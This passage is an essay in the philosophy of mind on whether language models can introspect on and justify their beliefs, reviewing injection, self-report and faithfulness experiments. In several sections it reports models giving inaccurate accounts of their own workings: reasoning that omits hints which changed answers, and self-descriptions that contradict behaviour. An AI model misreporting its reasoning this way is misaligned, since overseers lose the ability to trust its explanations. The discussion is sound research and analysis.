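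The third reanalysis concerned injected thoughts. In Lindsey's experiment, "a researcher changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true in the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

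This shows that the models weren't tracking injections specifically, though Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect. They acknowledge that a system could monitor its states without knowing where those states came from. A person who wakes up groggy can notice it without knowing whether a pill or a bad night caused it. An access internalist can therefore accept that models confuse prompts with injections. The result about memory and text is more serious for the internalist, because it concerns what an answer is based on.

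Aoki and colleagues ran another test for privileged access. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and to maximise a score, without saying that they calculated the score from its activations. For example, the score might rise when the activations represented the sentence as more positive. A model that could sense and adjust its activations might have learned to raise the score over 50 turns. With neutral sentences from film reviews, the activations became more positive whether the score rewarded this, penalised it or was random. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

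### The circuits behind the reports

If behaviour can't establish how a model produces its reports, researchers have to look inside the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the route from injection to report in open models and found two stages, in which early components respond to injections of many kinds and suppress later components that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

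*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also examined how this ability arises. After pre-training alone, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so its reports did not distinguish between the two. In another family of models, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Post-training also seems to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The paper suggests that models learn to deny having internal states, so a model that says it can't detect anything may be repeating what its training rewarded.

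In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues used a stricter task. They gave a model ten labelled words, changed its activations at one of them or at none, and asked which word the change was at. The text was always the same, and they scored only the first token of the reply so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing. Three models found the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the words. When nothing had changed, the models correctly said so 63% to 89% of the time.

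The attention component of each layer consists of many parallel units called heads. Zou and colleagues identified 32 "gate" heads in each model that influence whether it reports a change, and one or two "router" heads that help select which word it names. When they combined gate activity from a change at one word with router activity from a change at a second word, the model usually named the second word. When they returned the gate heads to their normal activity, the model tended to report no change.

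So the reports have identifiable internal causes, which is strong evidence that they meet Lindsey's grounding criterion. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, as long as the report is accurate, depends internally on the change, and doesn't merely translate the change into words. Singh and colleagues require a separate second-order process. The gate heads could be part of such a process, or they could work like the smoke alarm, and turning them on and off in an experiment can't by itself show which.

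Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, question how much such tasks require of a model. They injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The probe was right 37.2% of the time on an untrained network with random weights, compared with 11.1% by chance. Early in pre-training, the probe reached 98.3% while the model was still guessing at random. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

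A network's structure therefore carries traces of a large disturbance forward whether or not the network has learned anything. A model could learn to read those traces without being able to inspect the rest of its computation. Rubin and colleagues add that their probe may not use the same information as the model, and that the model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when they injected the pattern at a later layer. Their results make success at this task much weaker evidence that a model has general access to its own computation, though they don't rule out introspection.

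Researchers still disagree about whether anomaly detection counts as introspection, and nobody has directly shown a second-order representation. For an access internalist, the most important open question is whether any of these findings also apply to states that arise naturally. A model could detect large artificial disturbances without having access to the state that led it from Dallas to Austin.

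### Reporting what caused a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report causes that developers had trained into them. They invented 100 characters and gave each one a kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. The researchers randomly assigned each character five priorities, such as how much ceiling height or natural light counted for or against a condo. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without stating the priorities. They then worked out the models' actual priorities from new choices the models made, and separately asked the models to report how heavily they were weighing each feature.

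The table shows how well the reports matched the choices. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Reports compared with priorities | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's priorities | 0.10 | -0.01 |
| Trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained model after practice at accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Same model on characters it had no training on, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
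| On those characters, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models couldn't have used common sense to report the trained priorities, because the priorities were random. They also couldn't have inferred the priorities by rereading their choices, which were in separate conversations. The highest correlation anyone has found in a similar test of people is about 0.80. Plunkett and colleagues still don't claim that the models introspected, because learning a priority might also have taught a model to state it without introspection.

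These results are the best evidence that models have the second ability, but they concern general tendencies. A model could know that ceiling height usually matters to Macbeth without detecting what produced a particular choice. The experiment also tested reports of preferences, which aren't grounds for a belief because a preference for high ceilings isn't evidence that a proposition is true. An access internalist can still conclude that training may give a model access to some of what drives its outputs.

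In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau examined how accurate reports develop. They trained an open model with 32 billion weights on the same kind of choices. An early saved version's choices already correlated with the intended priorities at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. In a later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

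The early version resembles a chicken-sexer, because it acted on priorities that it couldn't describe. In the later version, the priorities seemed to sit in earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use information only if it is in those layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller model, its reports were better than when they also trained later layers.

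They then compared 32 accurate reporters with 32 inaccurate ones, measuring how much each trained component of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns of contribution was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This suggests that the accurate models relied more on the same internal states for both tasks. Their reports would then depend on what they report, as Lindsey's second criterion requires, although at 0.34 the two patterns still differ considerably.

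### Knowledge of language, risk and addition

Models do less well at reporting on things they learned in the ordinary way. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability, and separately asked it questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The models were accurate by both methods, but the two methods often gave different answers.

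A model's answers about grammar could match its own probabilities fairly well just because all good models agree about grammar. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a near twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting words. When asked about grammar, a model seems to judge the sentence afresh, without using what it relies on when it writes. Similarly, a model that says it is confident about Okayama might be evaluating the claim with a different process from the one that produced the answer.

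Some training does produce an advantage of this sort. In *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024), models trained to predict their own replies did better than other models trained to predict the same replies. The predicting model might have worked out its reply silently and then described it, which requires no knowledge of why it would reply that way. *Looking Inward* also reports that models had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway them. This is a bad result for the view that models have access to their grounds, since a believer should want to notice when a hint influences its beliefs.

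A model's reports about itself can also fail to reflect the causes of its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added patterns to the activations of four models while the models answered personality questionnaires or played games of risk. Patterns drawn from descriptions of risk-taking people clearly changed what the models said about themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but changed how they played in none of 40. Patterns drawn from the models' own choices changed how they played in all 16 tests and had little effect on the questionnaires. Combining the two kinds could usually make a model describe itself as cautious while it gambled, or the reverse.

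"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the total at about 92. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these pointed to 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the one and added the tens. Lindsey cites this kind of mistake as a failure of accuracy. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by whatever method predicted the right digits.

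The model's explanation is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but it isn't how the model reached that answer. By Leite's standard, the model might still be able to justify its answer with this explanation, but on a causal theory of basing, the explanation is irrelevant to whether the original answer was justified.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often do the same thing. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what influences choices, so an onlooker with the same theories would give much the same explanation. On their account, people often fail the privileged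 access test too. Lederman and Mahowald see a parallel with models that detect something odd and then guess what it is.

Later studies have had mixed results, and the correlation of 0.80 shows that people can sometimes report their priorities well. Still, if access internalists required believers always to know what caused their beliefs, many ordinary human beliefs would be unjustified, so they usually require access only to the evidence, not to its causal role. The shopper can see the stockings, even if she is wrong about why she chose them. A model with a guidebook page in its prompt might meet this requirement, because it can refer back to the page. When the prompt contains only the question, the experiments on causes don't identify any evidence that the model could refer to.

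### Steps written before an answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering. Each step becomes part of the model's input and can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68, and that the total is 408. When it writes the total, its input contains the two earlier results as propositions. A researcher could change 68 to 78 and see whether the total became 418. If it did, that would be good evidence that the model had used the step.

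A model's written reasoning can also leave out what changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in prompts, checked whether the hints changed a model's answers, and then looked for them in its reasoning. Models acknowledged the hints they had used in only a minority of cases. Plunkett and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what guides a model's output. For example, if a prompt mentions in passing that a professor thinks Koraku-en is in Osaka, a model might switch its answer to Osaka and write three sentences about the city's famous gardens without mentioning the professor. Its reasons would have the right form and anyone could examine them, but they would be a poor guide to why it changed its answer.

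A single count of unmentioned hints can't establish how faithful written reasoning is in general. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers can't observe a model's decision-making directly, so they use different proxies for faithfulness, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model. A reasoning step may also contribute to an answer that a hint influenced, just as Inspector Clouseau might have relied on both of his beliefs.

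Even when a model uses every step it writes, the steps don't fully explain its answer. The weights still have to produce "17 × 20 = 340", possibly through the same mixture of estimates that produced 95. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise showed that this is unavoidable, because a list of premises can't replace the act of inferring a conclusion from them. Written steps do make the unexplained parts smaller and easier to check. For an access internalist, this is a gain, because the model can return to a written step, reconsider it and offer it in defence of the answer.

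### Citations and machine-checked proofs

A model with a search engine can cite a page that places Koraku-en in Okayama. The page provides a public reason in propositional form, which the model can read without introspection. It doesn't matter that anyone else could read the same page, because privileged access is a test of whether a model is detecting its own states, and internalists never required evidence about a garden to be private.

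A model can still cite a page that its belief isn't based on. People sometimes write a sentence from memory and look for a source later, and a model could do the same. The page would give the model justification to believe that the garden is in Okayama, but its belief might rest on its weights instead. Replacing the page with one that says Osaka would help distinguish a belief based on the page from one based on the weights. If the model still said Okayama and cited the page anyway, its belief would not be based on the page. If it pointed out the conflict, it would be treating the page as evidence, even if it sensibly continued to trust its memory.

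Mathematical proofs go further than citations because they can establish a conclusion without requiring readers to trust the author. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is even because any two odd numbers can be written as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1). A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof in a formal language only if every step follows from earlier steps and stated assumptions by fixed rules. If a model writes this proof in such a language and the checker accepts it, the theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether the model reasoned carefully, tried thousands of variations or copied a pattern from a textbook.

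A proof can provide excellent grounds even if it shows almost nothing about how it was found. One can still doubt whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, whether the assumptions are acceptable, and whether the checker works. A model can consider all of these by reading, as a mathematician can.

Internalists and reliabilists should therefore disagree less about a model that believes a theorem because of a checked proof. A mentalist can cite the activations that represent the proof, an access internalist can cite the premises that the model can review, and a reliabilist can cite the very low error rate of believing what a good checker accepts. But the model must believe the theorem because of the proof. If it was already certain for some bad reason and would have stayed certain even if the checker had rejected every attempt, it has justification to believe the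 theorem, but its belief isn't justified. Most things people ask models about, such as whether Koraku-en is in Okayama, also have no proof of this kind.

### Judging whether the cause was a good reason

Chisholm requires believers to be able to tell whether their grounds are good enough. There is much less evidence on whether models can do this than on whether they can detect injections or report priorities. Researchers have mostly measured a related ability, whether a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, does this in a section called meta-evaluation. A model answers one of 453 questions and then, with its reasoning still in view, states its confidence. The test compares that confidence with whether the answer was correct.

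Good calibration would be useful here, but a model can have it without assessing its reasons. The network that detected Covid from the space above patients' shoulders could have been accurately confident on images from its two datasets, since the clue worked there. To judge the clue, it would have had to recognise that the space above someone's shoulders is a bad reason to diagnose Covid. Plunkett and colleagues also point out that a model might judge its accuracy by rereading its answer or by common sense, without knowing how it produced it.

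Language models can evaluate reasons that someone gives them. If asked whether a professor's passing remark settles where a garden is, a good model will answer that it doesn't. But if a model changed its answer to Osaka because of that remark, and its explanation mentioned only Osaka's gardens, it would evaluate the wrong reason when asked to check its own reasoning. A model has to identify the real cause of its answer before it can judge whether that cause is a good reason, so failures to identify causes limit how well it can evaluate its own reasons.

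A direct test would hold the answer fixed and change what produced it. On the question about Dallas, for example, researchers could block the inference through Texas in some trials and the direct association with Austin in others. They would keep only the trials in which the model still answered "Austin" and ask the model how well supported its answer was. They would also have to rule out that the model was merely detecting interference, perhaps by adding equally large changes that left both routes intact. A model that could judge its own grounds should give a lower rating when only the association remained. If it gave the same rating in both cases, it would fail to meet Chisholm's demand on this question, however well it could explain why Austin is the capital of Texas.
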